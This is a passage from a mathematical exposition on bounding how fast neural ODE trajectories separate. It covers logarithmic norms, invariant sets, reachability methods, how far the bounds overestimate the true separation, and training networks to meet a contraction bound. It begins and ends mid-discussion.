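For $\tanh(Rx)$ on the box of half-width 0.1, both tests give $-0.572$, compared with the true value of $-0.823$. The difference comes from the interval matrix, so computing the maximum over that matrix exactly cannot remove it.

### Keeping the trajectories in the region

All these constants are valid only while the trajectories stay in the region where the constants were computed. For example, let $dx/dt = 1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with starting points $-0.6$ and $-0.4$. The slope of the right-hand side is 0 between these points, so the local constant is 0, and the distance would stay at 0.2 if that constant remained valid. But both trajectories cross zero, where the slope becomes 1, and by $T = 1$ they are 0.33 apart.

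To know that the constant applies, one must know where the trajectories go, and the separation bound is supposed to answer exactly that question. A continuation argument resolves the circularity. Choose a reference trajectory, a radius $\rho$, and a number $c$ that bounds $\mu(J)$ on the ball of radius $\rho$ around the reference at every time up to $T$. Suppose another trajectory starts within $\varepsilon$ of the reference, where

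$$\varepsilon\,\max(1, e^{cT}) < \rho.$$

If this trajectory left the moving ball, there would be a first time $t^*$ at which its distance from the reference reached $\rho$. Up to $t^*$ both states lie in the ball, which is convex, so the growth inequality applies and the distance at $t^*$ is at most $e^{ct^*}\varepsilon$. This is less than $\rho$, a contradiction. The trajectory therefore stays in the ball, and the bound holds, up to time $T$. Any two trajectories that start in the smaller ball also separate at a rate of at most $c$, because both stay in the larger one.

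One can find $\rho$ by trial. For $\tanh(Rx)$ in $\ell_1$, suppose the reference is the origin, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $T = 1$. On the $\ell_1$ ball of radius $\rho$, the first neuron's input is at most $2\rho$ in absolute value. For small $\rho$, the first column determines the constant, which is $2\tanh^2(2\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the distance bound is 0.108, which exceeds $\rho$, so the check fails. With $\rho = 0.11$, the bound is 0.1098, so the check succeeds. Distances can then grow by at most 10%, compared with a factor of 7.4 under the global constant of 2.

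If $c$ is positive and $T$ is long, there may be no radius that works. A larger ball gives more room but also contains more slopes, which can raise $c$ by more than the extra room can offset.

### Invariant sets

The check is unnecessary on a set that no trajectory can leave. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories*, point out that such sets exist when the constant is negative on a region around an equilibrium. Any ball centred on the equilibrium and contained in the region is invariant, because a trajectory's distance to the equilibrium only shrinks.

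A constant of 0 is enough to keep trajectories in the ball, and the ball's norm can differ from the norm used for the local constant. The vector field $\tanh(Rx)$ has an equilibrium at the origin and a global $\ell_\infty$ constant of 0, so the box of half-width 0.1 around the origin is invariant. All three local constants in the table above therefore hold at all times for trajectories that start in the box.

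An invariant set can be large. Consider $dx/dt = \mathrm{ReLU}(Rx + b)$ with $b = (1, 1)$. The neurons' inputs $u = Rx + b$ follow $du/dt = R\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$. If $u_1 = 0$ and $u_2 \ge 0$, then $du_1/dt = u_2 \ge 0$, and the same holds with the indices swapped, so inputs that start nonnegative stay nonnegative. On the whole set where both neurons are on, the Jacobian is $R$, and $\ell_\infty$ distances shrink at rate 1. Trajectories that start near the origin move close to $(1, 1)$, far outside any small starting box, but they never leave this set.

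A region on which the Jacobian condition holds need not be invariant, and the definition that Harapanahalli and colleagues use does not require it to be. Their tracking guarantee instead assumes that a tube around the reference trajectory lies inside the region. In their quadrotor simulations, some trajectories left the certified region and came back. They suggest that the true system may be more robust than the bounds can show, but the certificate does not cover those excursions.

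### Following a simulated trajectory

A ball large enough for the whole time up to $T$ may contain many slopes that do not occur together. Maidens and Arcak (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems Using Matrix Measures*, therefore divide the time into short steps. They wanted to enclose all states that a system can reach, to prove that none is unsafe. Much of the later work started from this method.

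They simulate one trajectory with states $x_0, x_1, \dots$ at times $t_0, t_1, \dots$ and keep a radius $\delta_i$ around each state, starting from $\delta_0 = \varepsilon$. If no trajectory moves faster than $V$, then during a step of length $h$ everything that starts within $\delta_i$ of $x_i$ stays within $\delta_i + Vh$ of it. This crude ball involves no logarithmic norm, so there is no circularity. Let $c_i$ be the largest value of $\mu(J)$ on it. The next radius is

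$$\delta_{i+1} = e^{c_ih}\,\delta_i.$$

The speed limit $V$ must hold on a set that contains all the trajectories, such as an invariant set. Once the method has produced a tube, one can compute a smaller $V$ on it and run the method again. If the solver makes an error of up to $\kappa$ in each step, adding $\kappa$ to each new radius accounts for it.

For a tanh layer, $V = 1$ bounds the speed everywhere in $\ell_\infty$, because no component of $\tanh(Ax + b)$ exceeds 1 in absolute value. For $\tanh(Rx)$, with the reference trajectory starting at $(1, 1)$ and an initial radius of 0.05, using ten steps up to $T = 1$ guarantees that distances from the reference shrink to at most 0.81 of their initial values. Using a hundred steps, with a smaller crude ball at each, lowers this factor to 0.62. Very small disturbances actually shrink to 0.52 of their initial size, and the global constant gives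 a factor of only 1.

Maidens and Arcak's method required the user to supply a formula for the bound on $\mu(J)$. Fan (2016), in *Automatic Simulation-Driven Reachability Using Matrix Measures*, automated this step with interval matrices and replaced the speed limit with Grönwall's bound. Over a short step $h$, the factor $e^{Lh}$ is close to 1, so the ordinary Lipschitz constant $L$ is good enough to find a crude region, even though it would be useless over the whole time interval.

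Fan's example is the system $dv/dt = \tfrac12(v^2 + w^2)$, $dw/dt = -v$, for $v$ in $[-2, -1]$ and $w$ in $[2, 3]$. A fast method takes the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian at the centre of the box and adds a bound on the Jacobian's variation, which gives a rate of 1.018. The exact maximum of the Euclidean logarithmic norm over the interval matrix is 0.618. Fan gets a rate of $-0.3$ by also optimising a change of coordinates.

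On this box, however, $v$ rises at a rate of at least 2.5, so every trajectory leaves within 0.4 time units. Over that time, the rate 0.618 bounds growth by a factor of 1.28. The rate $-0.3$ gives a factor of 1.57 after conversion back to Euclidean distance, so the lower rate gives the worse bound.

Maidens and Arcak applied the step-by-step method to models of protein transcription with up to 200 coordinates, using a weighted $\ell_1$ norm in which the system contracts. For a two-dimensional electronic oscillator, enclosing the reachable states at 400 time points took 158 seconds in a fixed Euclidean norm. Choosing new norm weights at every step gave tighter sets but took 7,979 seconds. If one ball around the initial states is too coarse, several smaller balls can cover them, but the number needed grows like $\varepsilon^{-n}$.

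A single radius also hides differences between coordinates. Arcak and Maidens (2017), in *Simulation-based reachability analysis for nonlinear systems using componentwise contraction properties*, split the state vector into components and bound each separately. With one coordinate per component, let $G$ be the matrix with upper ends on the diagonal and largest absolute values elsewhere. The coordinate gaps then satisfy

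$$|w(t)| \le e^{Gt}\,|w(0)|$$

entry by entry. For the interval matrix of $\tanh(Rx)$ on the box of half-width 0.1, this gives an $\ell_\infty$ factor of 0.57 at $T = 1$, while the single rate $-0.359$ gives 0.70.

### Splitting the region

Smaller boxes give narrower slope intervals, so one can cover the region with small boxes, compute a constant for each, and take the largest as the constant for the whole region. If the region is convex and every box uses the same norm, this constant holds even when two trajectories are in different boxes, because the logarithmic norm is convex.

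In December 2025, Davydov tested this on an inverted pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and an angular velocity. One network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons controlled the pendulum, and another with two hidden layers of 32 defined a norm that varies with the state. The design started with a $16 \times 16$ grid of rectangles and allowed a finer grid if training stalled. Each time all rectangles passed the eigenvalue test, the region grew. After 20,000 training epochs, it covered angles up to about 160° on either side and angular velocities up to 5.33. The paper gives no run time.

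The method sets the target rate to 0 for simplicity, so the test shows that distances in the learned norm do not grow, but not that they shrink at a particular rate. The test also does not show that trajectories stay in the rectangle.

When the goal is only verification, Davydov proposes splitting only the boxes that fail. Halving every side of a box produces $2^n$ pieces, or 4 for the pendulum and 1,024 for a system with ten coordinates. The interval Jacobians become exact as the pieces shrink, but the single-eigenvalue test still does not account for cancellation, so some contracting systems would fail it no matter how fine the grid is.

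Harapanahalli and colleagues avoided the growth in dimension by splitting only two of their quadrotor's ten coordinates, the roll and pitch angles, into ten parts each. With 100 pieces and 1,024 sign vectors, training and certification together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

The certified contraction rate is 0.1 in a norm whose squared length lies between 1 and 50 times the squared Euclidean length. Converting back to the Euclidean norm introduces a factor of up to $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$, so the certificate guarantees that the Euclidean distance between trajectories is smaller than its initial value only after about 20 seconds, and only for trajectories that meet the tube condition.

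Splitting can also follow the trajectories. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) estimates the contraction rate of each interval of reachable states and uses it to decide when and where to split. Its algorithm separates the splitting from the analysis of the neural network, so it does not have to repeat the slow network analysis for every piece. The paper reports a sizable gain in accuracy in a fraction of the run time of existing methods.

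### Comparing with one known trajectory

To certify the label of one image, we only need to compare other trajectories with the one that starts at that image, not all pairs of trajectories. Harapanahalli and Coogan use this by moving from the known state $x'$ to another state $x$ one coordinate at a time, instead of along the straight segment between them.

The mean value theorem on each leg gives

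$$f(x) - f(x') = M(x - x'),$$

where column $j$ of $M$ comes from the leg on which $x_j$ changes. On that leg, the coordinates after $j$ still have their known values. When the states range over a box, the first column therefore needs a bound only along a line, the second only over a two-dimensional face, and just the last column over the full box.

The smallest interval matrix for $M$ is never larger than the smallest one for the Jacobian, so using $M$ never loosens the interval bounds. In $\ell_1$ this is true even without intervals, because the $\ell_1$ formula treats each column separately. In other norms, the bound without intervals may get worse, because $M$ can combine columns from different states into a matrix that is not the Jacobian at any state. The result also depends on the order of the coordinates.

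One of their examples is

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 - x_1x_2,$$

on the set where $x_1 \ge -\delta$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The Jacobian has the entry $-x_2$ in its first column, so its $\ell_1$ logarithmic norm has no upper bound on this set. When the known trajectory is the equilibrium at the origin, that entry takes the known value $x_2 = 0$. The constant becomes $-1 + \delta$, and all trajectories in the set converge to the origin.

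They also enclosed the states that a robot arm with four coordinates could reach over 10 seconds. With an initial radius of 0.04, the new method succeeded where the method based on ordinary Jacobians failed.

A single layer allows a sharper comparison. For neuron $i$,

$$\sigma(u_i) - \sigma(u_i') = d_i\,(u_i - u_i'),$$

where $d_i$ is the slope of the straight line between the two points on the graph of $\sigma$. The velocity difference is then exactly $DA(x - x')$, with these secant slopes in $D$. They vary less than the derivatives. For tanh with a known input of 0 and another of 0.5, the secant slope is 0.924, while the derivative at 0.5 is 0.786. On the box of half-width 0.1, the $\ell_\infty$ constant for distances from the origin therefore improves from $-0.786$ to $-0.924$.

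For ReLU, the secant slope between a known input of 1 and any other input from $-1$ to 3 is between 0.5 and 1, although the derivative can be 0 in that range.

Earlier, integrating the local rate for $\tanh(Rx)$ between the origin and the trajectory from $(1, 1)$ gave a factor of 0.52, while the true factor is 0.42. With secant slopes, the rate at state $(s, s)$ is exactly $-\tanh(s)/s$, and the bound equals the true factor. However, this bound covers only distances from the known trajectory. To bound the distance between two other trajectories, one has to add the bounds on their distances from the known one.

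### Saturated neurons

A tanh neuron whose input stays far from zero has a small slope throughout the region. If the input is at least 2 in absolute value, the slope is at most 0.071, and at 3 it is at most 0.0099. Matzakos (2026), in *Activation Saturation and Floquet Spectrum Collapse in Neural ODEs*, uses this for fields with several layers. If $q$ hidden layers have slopes of at most $\delta$ on a convex region, then

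$$\|J\|_2 \le \delta^q \prod_k \|A_k\|_2,$$

where $A_k$ are the weight matrices and no tanh slope exceeds 1. Distances grow at no more than this rate while the trajectories stay in the region. Every neuron in a saturated layer must keep the sign of its input, since its slope would otherwise pass through 1.

For the field $-R\tanh(Rx + b)$, the product of the norms gives a bound of 17.1. If the biases keep both hidden inputs at least 2 away from zero, the saturation of tanh lowers the bound to 1.21. The growth factor that the bound allows over time $T = 1$ then falls from about $2.6 \times 10^7$ to 3.3.

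The logarithmic norm gives a tighter bound from the same information. The Euclidean constant of this field is 0.201 for slopes in $[0, 1]$. Multiplying all slopes by $\delta$ multiplies the worst-case constant by $\delta$, so slopes of at most 0.071 give a constant of 0.014, which limits growth to 1.4%.

Saturation also limits contraction. The norm of $J$ bounds how fast distances can shrink as well as how fast they can grow, so a saturated field can change them only slowly. Matzakos proves that trajectories near a periodic orbit can approach or leave it only at a rate that tends to 0 as saturation deepens. This may explain why, in an earlier experiment, neural ODEs with tanh failed to reproduce the oscillations of a model neuron, while the same models with SiLU succeeded.

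## How far the bounds overestimate the true separation

A bound of the form $e^{cT}$ can be loose even when $c$ is exactly the fastest growth rate that any pair of trajectories reaches at any instant. The bound is close to the true separation only if one pair keeps separating at that rate up to time $T$, which rarely happens. The worst slopes may never occur in the order that growth requires, the separation may turn away from the direction of fastest growth, or the worst states may lie far from anything the network processes.

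### An exact constant with a loose exponential

Take the layer $dx/dt = \mathrm{ReLU}(Rx)$, where $R$ has rows $(-2, 1)$ and $(2, -3)$. Its Euclidean constant, 0.303, is exact and comes from the pattern with only the second neuron active. A trajectory that starts at $(1, 0)$ keeps this pattern for ever: the first neuron's input rises from $-2$ but never passes $-4/3$. Small separations $w$ around it follow

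$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 0, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 2w_1 - 3w_2.$$

As in the earlier $\ell_1$ comparison, the second coordinate approaches $\tfrac23w_1$. A separation along $(1, 0.303)$ grows at the full rate of 0.303, but it immediately starts turning towards $(1, \tfrac23)$, where growth stops. No separation can grow by more than a factor of $\sqrt{13}/3 \approx 1.202$, which is the growth from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, \tfrac23)$.

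No other sequence of slopes produces more growth. The second neuron can lengthen a separation only while $w_2/w_1$ is between 0 and $\tfrac23$, and the first only while it is above 2. Both push the ratio towards the range from $\tfrac23$ to 2. Inside that range neither neuron can lengthen the separation, and no choice of slopes takes the ratio out of it. Euclidean distances therefore never grow by more than a factor of 1.202, for any two trajectories, any bias and any $T$.

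| $T$ | True largest factor | Euclidean bound | $\ell_\infty$ bound converted to $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.030 | 1.031 | 1.414 |
| 1 | 1.184 | 1.354 | 1.414 |
| 3 | 1.202 | 2.48 | 1.414 |
| 10 | 1.202 | 20.7 | 1.414 |

The Euclidean bound is almost exact over a short time, but by $T = 10$ it is 17 times too large, and it keeps growing. The $\ell_\infty$ constant is 0, so the $\ell_\infty$ bound never grows, and converting it to Euclidean distance multiplies it by $\sqrt2$ only once. From about $T = 1.14$, this converted bound is tighter than the one computed directly in the Euclidean norm.

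### Tanh and ReLU over time

The tanh layer built from $R$ has the same global constants and is subject to the same limit of 1.202. Its trajectories differ from those of the ReLU layer because a ReLU neuron outputs 0 when it is off, while a saturated tanh neuron outputs 1 or $-1$, which keeps the state moving.

The growth rate gets close to 0.303 only when the first neuron is saturated and the second has input 0, the only input at which tanh has slope 1. Suppose the first neuron outputs $-1$. The second neuron's input then moves away from 0 at an initial speed of 2. After half a time unit, the slope of tanh at that input has fallen to 0.76. The input settles near $-0.80$, where the slope is $5/9$ and the growth rate can be at most 0.168. Meanwhile, the first neuron's input moves back towards 0 at a speed of about $4/3$, which ends the saturation.

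Every trajectory of this tanh layer approaches the same equilibrium, near which the Jacobian is close to $R$ and separations decay like $e^{-t}$. The ratio of the bound to the true separation therefore eventually grows without limit for any given pair of trajectories, even with the $\ell_\infty$ constant of 0. No bound that covers all states can show this decay, because tanh slopes come arbitrarily close to 0 far from the origin. By contrast, two ReLU trajectories that start at $(1, 0)$ and $(1 + \varepsilon, 0)$ stay about $1.2\varepsilon$ apart forever.

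Saturation also limits how large a network's activity can become. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) compares the Lyapunov spectra of large tanh networks with those of networks whose activation is linear above a threshold, like ReLU. In the threshold-linear networks, the long-run growth rate of disturbances rises with connection strength until the activity diverges.

### Slope sequences that no trajectory follows

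For a single layer with an invertible weight matrix, every slope pattern occurs somewhere. It does not follow that a trajectory can visit the patterns in the most harmful order. The two-neuron network

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ -4 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

shows how much this can matter. It is the example of Gokhale and colleagues with $g = 4$, for which some sequence of slope patterns makes separations grow without limit. In the plain Euclidean norm the constant is 1, which allows a growth factor of about 22,000 by $T = 10$.

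Yet with tanh or ReLU all trajectories of this network converge to one equilibrium, whatever the bias. The diagonal of $W$ is zero, so the trace of the Jacobian is $-2$ for every slope pattern, and the flow shrinks all areas at rate 2. A trajectory that returned to its starting point would enclose a region whose area never changed, which is impossible. In the plane, a bounded trajectory that cannot form a loop has to approach an equilibrium, and this network has only one. The growing sequence of patterns exists on paper, but no trajectory can keep following it. (This argument works only in two dimensions.)

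The same caveat applies to Guglielmi and colleagues' bound for time-dependent weights. Deciding whether a trajectory can follow the worst slopes would require analysing the trajectories, and the worst-case constant is designed to make that analysis unnecessary.

### States far from the data

A supremum over all states can also be too large because of states that the network never sees. One of the examples of Harapanahalli and Coogan makes the extreme case explicit:

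$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 - \arctan(x_1)\,x_2 + \cos 2\pi t, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2.$$

At $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -K$, a small separation in the first coordinate grows at rate $K - 1$. Since $K$ can be arbitrarily large, the global constant is infinite in every norm. But the second coordinate decays, so no trajectory stays in the region where such separations grow. The Euclidean distance to any trajectory with $x_2 = 0$ provably falls at least as fast as $e^{-0.21t}$ from every starting state.

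Their next example shows that restricting the region is not always enough. The Jacobian has the eigenvalue 0 at one corner of the square $[-1,1]^2$, so no norm certifies contraction on the whole square. In a suitable weighted norm, the distance to the equilibrium at the origin still shrinks at rate 0.45 for trajectories that start in a ball of that norm inside the square. The loss comes from comparing all pairs of states when only distances from the origin matter.

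### Large random networks

Random networks allow a comparison at a realistic size. Wang and Dai (2026), in *Full Lyapunov Spectra of Random Neural Networks, Part I*, study the Hopfield-type model

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + W\tanh(x)$$

with $N$ neurons and independent Gaussian weights of variance $g^2/N$. The gain $g$ sets the strength of the connections. For $g > 1$ the activity of a large network is chaotic. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which a small disturbance grows along such a trajectory in the long run.

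We can compare the bounds' exponents with two rates at the origin, where all tanh slopes are 1 and the Jacobian is $-I + W$. The rates are the Jacobian's Euclidean logarithmic norm, about $\sqrt2\,g - 1$, and its spectral abscissa, about $g - 1$. The global constant is at least as large as this logarithmic norm.

| Gain $g$ | Fastest instantaneous rate at the origin | Long-run rate if the state stayed at the origin | Largest Lyapunov exponent |
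|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.012 |
| 1.5 | 1.12 | 0.5 | 0.047 |
| 2.5 | 2.54 | 1.5 | 0.176 |

At $g = 1.5$, the growth rate drops from 1.12 to 0.5 because disturbances do not stay in the directions of fastest growth, and from 0.5 to 0.047 because the network does not stay at the origin. Over ten time units, a disturbance would grow by a factor of about 74,000 at the first rate and about 1.6 at the last. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how loose the bound is, because a Lyapunov exponent is a long-run average and some disturbances grow faster than that for a while.

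How long the slopes persist matters too. Wang and Dai took histories of tanh slopes from their theory and replayed them at different speeds through a linear network, leaving the leak unchanged. At any single moment the Jacobians have the same distribution at every replay speed, so a constant computed from Jacobians at single instants does not change. The average of all the exponents also stays at exactly $-1$. But in networks of 4,096 neurons with $g = 1.3$, playing the histories three times as fast reduced the average number of growing directions from 10 to 2.5.

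### How the constants scale with width

Let $A$ be an $n \times n$ weight matrix with independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/n$. The off-diagonal entries of its symmetric part have variance $1/(2n)$. By the semicircle law, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part, which is $\mu_2(A)$, approaches $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ as the layer gets wider.

The same number appears in work on the numerical range, the set of values $x^*Ax$ over all complex unit vectors $x$, whose largest real part is $\mu_2(A)$. Collins, Gawron and colleagues (2013), in *Numerical range for random matrices*, proved that the numerical range of complex Gaussian matrices converges to a disk of radius $\sqrt2$, while the eigenvalues fill a disk of radius 1. The difference between the radii is how far the initial growth rate can exceed the long-run rate. Collins and colleagues also found the same limiting disk for upper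 triangular Gaussian matrices whose eigenvalues are all zero. In a linear flow with such a matrix, every neuron takes input only from neurons later in a fixed order. Disturbances can initially grow at rate 1.41, but in the long run they grow only like a power of $t$.

The earlier estimate $c_2 \le \tfrac12(\mu_2(A) + \|A\|_2)$ applies to the whole layer. The ordinary norm $\|A\|_2$ approaches 2 as the width grows, so with slopes in $[0, 1]$ the Euclidean constant lies between about 1.41 and 1.71 at any large width.

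In $\ell_\infty$, the constant depends on the largest row sum of absolute values. An entry has average absolute value $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, so the absolute values in a row sum to about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$.

| Width $n$ | $\mu_2(A)$ | Typical row value in $\ell_\infty$ | $\mu_\infty(A)$, the largest row | With the best diagonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 1.4 | 6.3 | about 7.7 | about 6.3 |
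| 784 | about 1.4 | 22 | about 24 | about 22 |

Diagonal weights hardly reduce the overestimate. The smallest logarithmic norm they can give is the spectral abscissa of the Metzler majorant. The majorant's off-diagonal entries are all positive and have the same average, so its leading eigenvalue is close to the typical row sum. The weights even out differences between rows but do not remove the growth with $\sqrt n$. The same holds in $\ell_1$.

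At $n = 64$ and $T = 1$, the direct $\ell_\infty$ bound is about 2,200. The Euclidean bound is at most about 5.5, and converting it to $\ell_\infty$ multiplies it by 8, which gives about 44. For a wide layer with weights like these, the Euclidean norm is therefore better even for $\ell_\infty$ disturbances, unless $T$ is short. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is better for $R$ at large $T$ because $R$ has strong self-inhibition and only one connection into each neuron.

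The same difference appears with a leak term, as in $dx/dt = -x + \sigma(gAx)$ with $\sigma = \tanh$. The equilibrium at the origin becomes unstable at $g = 1$, so contraction cannot be certified for larger $g$. The Euclidean constant certifies contraction up to at least $g = 0.58$ at any large width, while the $\ell_\infty$ constant certifies it only up to about $g = 0.13$ for 64 neurons and $g = 0.04$ for 784.

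With a hidden layer, multiplying norms loosens the bound further. For two independent Gaussian matrices, the product of the ordinary norms is about 4. The Euclidean logarithmic norm of the matrices' product is at most its numerical radius, which stays below 2 according to *Numerical ranges of non-normal random matrices* (2026).

These figures describe a layer at random initialisation, when its weights are independent Gaussians. Training changes that distribution, and it can add self-inhibition or make the weight matrix sparse, both of which favour $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. For a trained layer, one therefore has to compute all three constants.

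### Measuring the gap on a trained network

To find out how loose a bound is, one needs a lower bound on the true growth. Any simulated pair of trajectories provides one, namely the ratio of their final to their initial distance. A more systematic method integrates the Jacobian along a trajectory:

$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt} = J(x(t))\,\Psi, \qquad \Psi(0) = I.$$

The matrix $\Psi(T)$ is the Jacobian of the flow. It maps a very small change in this input to the resulting change in the output, so its norm is the largest factor by which such a change can grow. The smallest constant $C$ valid for all states is the largest such norm over all inputs, so each computed norm is a lower bound on $C$, apart from solver error.

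Three numbers then show where the slack comes from:

$$\ln\|\Psi(T)\| \;\le\; \int_0^T \mu\big(J(x(t))\big)\,dt \;\le\; cT.$$

The right-hand gap comes from slopes and states that this trajectory does not visit, and local bounds can reduce it. Only a better norm can reduce the left-hand gap, which comes from directions that do not persist. For the ReLU trajectory from $(1, 0)$, the right-hand gap in $\ell_2$ is zero, so the left-hand gap accounts for the whole overestimate.

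Computing $\Psi$ for a state with 64 coordinates requires solving 64 extra linear equations, one for each column. For larger states, one can follow a single direction forwards through $dv/dt = Jv$ and then back through the transposed equation. Repeating this converges to the largest Euclidean factor without computing all of $\Psi$.

Testing random directions is a poor way to estimate the worst-case separation. In the linear flow of a large Gaussian matrix $A$, the root-mean-square growth of a random direction by $T = 1$ is only a factor of about 1.51, whereas the worst direction grows by a factor of at least $e \approx 2.72$ because the spectral abscissa is 1.

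Random starting points have a similar weakness. In *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) ask how many simulated endpoints are needed to locate the whole reachable set to a given accuracy. Their upper bound on this number contains the factor $e^{ncT}$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates and $c$ is the Euclidean one-sided Lipschitz constant. With ten coordinates and $cT = 1$, the factor is about 22,000. They also prove that, for expanding systems, no method that uses only random endpoints can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. Sharp corners of the starting set increase the number of samples needed, because few samples land near them. Only $1/24$ of a small disk centered on the tip of a 15° corner lies in the set, compared with about half of a disk centered on a smooth edge.

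Their planar experiments also include cases where the exponential bound is accurate. Under $dx_1/dt = 2x_1$, $dx_2/dt = 0$, separations along the first axis keep the same direction, so they grow by a factor of exactly $e^{2T}$. Across their test systems with known flows, the measured error followed $e^{cT}$, where $c$ is the one-sided Lipschitz constant rather than the ordinary one.

### Published comparisons

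Few publications report both a bound and a measured growth factor for a trained neural ODE. Matzakos comes closest, with a network of 256 tanh units trained to reproduce the Stuart–Landau oscillator, a planar system whose trajectories spiral onto the unit circle and go around it with period $2\pi$. After training, Matzakos multiplies the inputs of all hidden neurons by a scale factor $s$, and larger values push the neurons further into saturation. Matzakos then measures the eigenvalue of $\Psi(2\pi)$ with the larger absolute value, where $\Psi$ is taken along the circle.

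| Scale $s$ | Bound on the growth factor | Larger measured eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.17 \times 10^6$ | 1.18 |
| 2 | 131 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 1.165 | 0.962 |
| 7 | 1.001 | 1.000 |

At $s = 1$ the bound is about a million times the measured value. This gap is not enough to judge logarithmic norms, because the bound uses a product of ordinary norms, an eigenvalue can be much smaller than the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector, and the circle is a trajectory of the original oscillator, not exactly one of the trained network. The close agreement at $s = 4$ and $s = 7$ does not show that the bound is tight in general, since the hidden neurons are then so saturated that the network hardly changes distances and no longer reproduces the oscillator.

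For the exact oscillator, the overestimate comes entirely from using the ordinary norm, which ignores the sign of the growth. At the point $(1, 0)$ the Jacobian has rows $(-2, -1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and by symmetry its Euclidean norm and logarithmic norm are the same all round the circle. The ordinary norm is $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$, which gives a bound of almost four million after one turn. The logarithmic norm is 0, which gives a bound of 1. This is also the true factor for small disturbances, because neighbouring points on the circle keep their distance.

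Matzakos also measured slack at a single state, in a smaller network with 32 hidden units. At $s = 1$ the Jacobian's norm was 1.61, while the product bound gave 2.48. Splitting each slope matrix into two square roots and multiplying one into each neighbouring weight matrix lowered the bound to 2.13. At $s = 30$ the norm was 0.210, the product bound 1.98 and the refined bound 0.219, so the refinement removed nearly all the excess. The rate appears in an exponent, so an excess of 0.87 sustained for a time of $2\pi$ multiplies the bound by more than 200.

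De Marinis and colleagues set the Euclidean bounds of their image classifiers by design, and the published results give the classifiers' accuracy under attack. Accuracy does not measure how much the flow stretched a disturbance, because it also depends on the layers before and after the neural ODE and on how far each image is from a change of label. Computing $\|\Psi(1)\|_2$ for the test images would provide the missing measurement and would take little computation, since the state has only 64 coordinates.

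## Training a network to meet a bound

Ordinary training does not keep the constant small. De Marinis, Murari and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, trained an MNIST classifier with a neural ODE inside it and found a Euclidean constant of about 4.65. At $T = 1$ this allows the flow to stretch distances by a factor of up to 105. One way to lower the constant is to subtract a multiple of the identity from the weight matrix $A$ during training. Another is to compute the smallest change to $A$ that gives a chosen constant.

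### A minimum slope for the activation

Both procedures use an activation whose slope never falls below 0.1. If slopes can fall to 0, the Euclidean constant is positive whenever one neuron takes input from another, so bringing it to 0 would require deleting every connection between neurons. Subtracting a multiple of the identity can lower the constant but never bring it to 0. For the example matrix $R$, with rows $(-2, 1)$ and $(2, -3)$, subtracting $100I$ lowers it from 0.303 to about 0.01.

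If the activation's slopes are at least $m > 0$, subtracting $sI$ from the weight matrix changes the Jacobian by $-sD$, which lowers the constant by at least $ms$. A layer with constant $c > 0$ therefore needs a shift of at most $c/m$ to bring its constant to 0 or below. The minimum slope matters only for targets of 0 or below, so tanh and ReLU layers can reach any positive target without a change of activation.

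The activation in the 2025 experiments leaves positive inputs unchanged. For negative inputs, it follows tanh down to an input of about $-1.82$, where the slope has fallen to 0.1, and then continues as a straight line with that slope. (The formula printed in the 2024 paper omits the constant that joins the line to the curve, so the printed function has a jump.) Unlike ReLU, this activation still responds to negative inputs, and it never saturates as tanh does, so its output has no upper or lower limit. A certificate for a network with this activation does not apply to a tanh or ReLU network with the same weights.

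### Shifting by a multiple of the identity

Guglielmi and colleagues build the correction into training:

1. After initialisation, and again after every gradient step, compute the critical slope $m^\star$ of the current $A$, the lowest minimum slope for which the Euclidean constant is not positive.
2. If $m^\star \le 0.1$, keep $A$.
3. Otherwise subtract $sI$, raising $s$ in small equal steps until the constant is no longer positive.
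4. Take the next gradient step from the shifted matrix.

The critical slope of $R$ is 0.202, so $R$ needs a shift. The worst corner has slopes $(0.1, 1)$, and the largest eigenvalue there reaches 0 when

$$0.1\,(2 + s)(3 + s) = 1.05^2, \qquad s \approx 0.858.$$

With steps of 0.1, the procedure would stop at 0.9. A leak of only 0.15 would change the constant by the same amount, because a leak acts at full strength regardless of the slopes. The shift, by contrast, adds self-inhibition inside the activation, where a slope of 0.1 reduces it by nine tenths.

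### The smallest weight change

A shift treats all neurons alike, although only a few connections may cause the growth. De Marinis and colleagues instead look for the matrix $\Delta$ with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) such that

$$\max_D \mu_2\big(D(A + \Delta)\big) = \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the target constant. Keeping $\Delta$ small keeps the corrected network close to the trained one. Changing $A$ by $\Delta$ changes the velocity at a state $x$ by at most $\|\Delta\|_2\|x\|_2$, so the earlier bound for an erroneous vector field applies. At $T = 1$ the two flows differ by at most

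$$M\,\|\Delta\|_2\,\frac{e^\delta - 1}{\delta},$$

where $M$ is the greatest length that the state reaches along the original trajectory. (For $\delta = 0$ the fraction is 1.)

The method writes $\Delta = \varepsilon E$, where $E$ has Frobenius norm 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change.

The inner loop fixes $\varepsilon$ and improves the direction $E$. It finds the worst slopes $D$ for $A + \varepsilon E$ by the search described for the Euclidean constant, then computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the symmetric part of $D(A + \varepsilon E)$, with unit eigenvectors $x_i$. The quantity to minimise is

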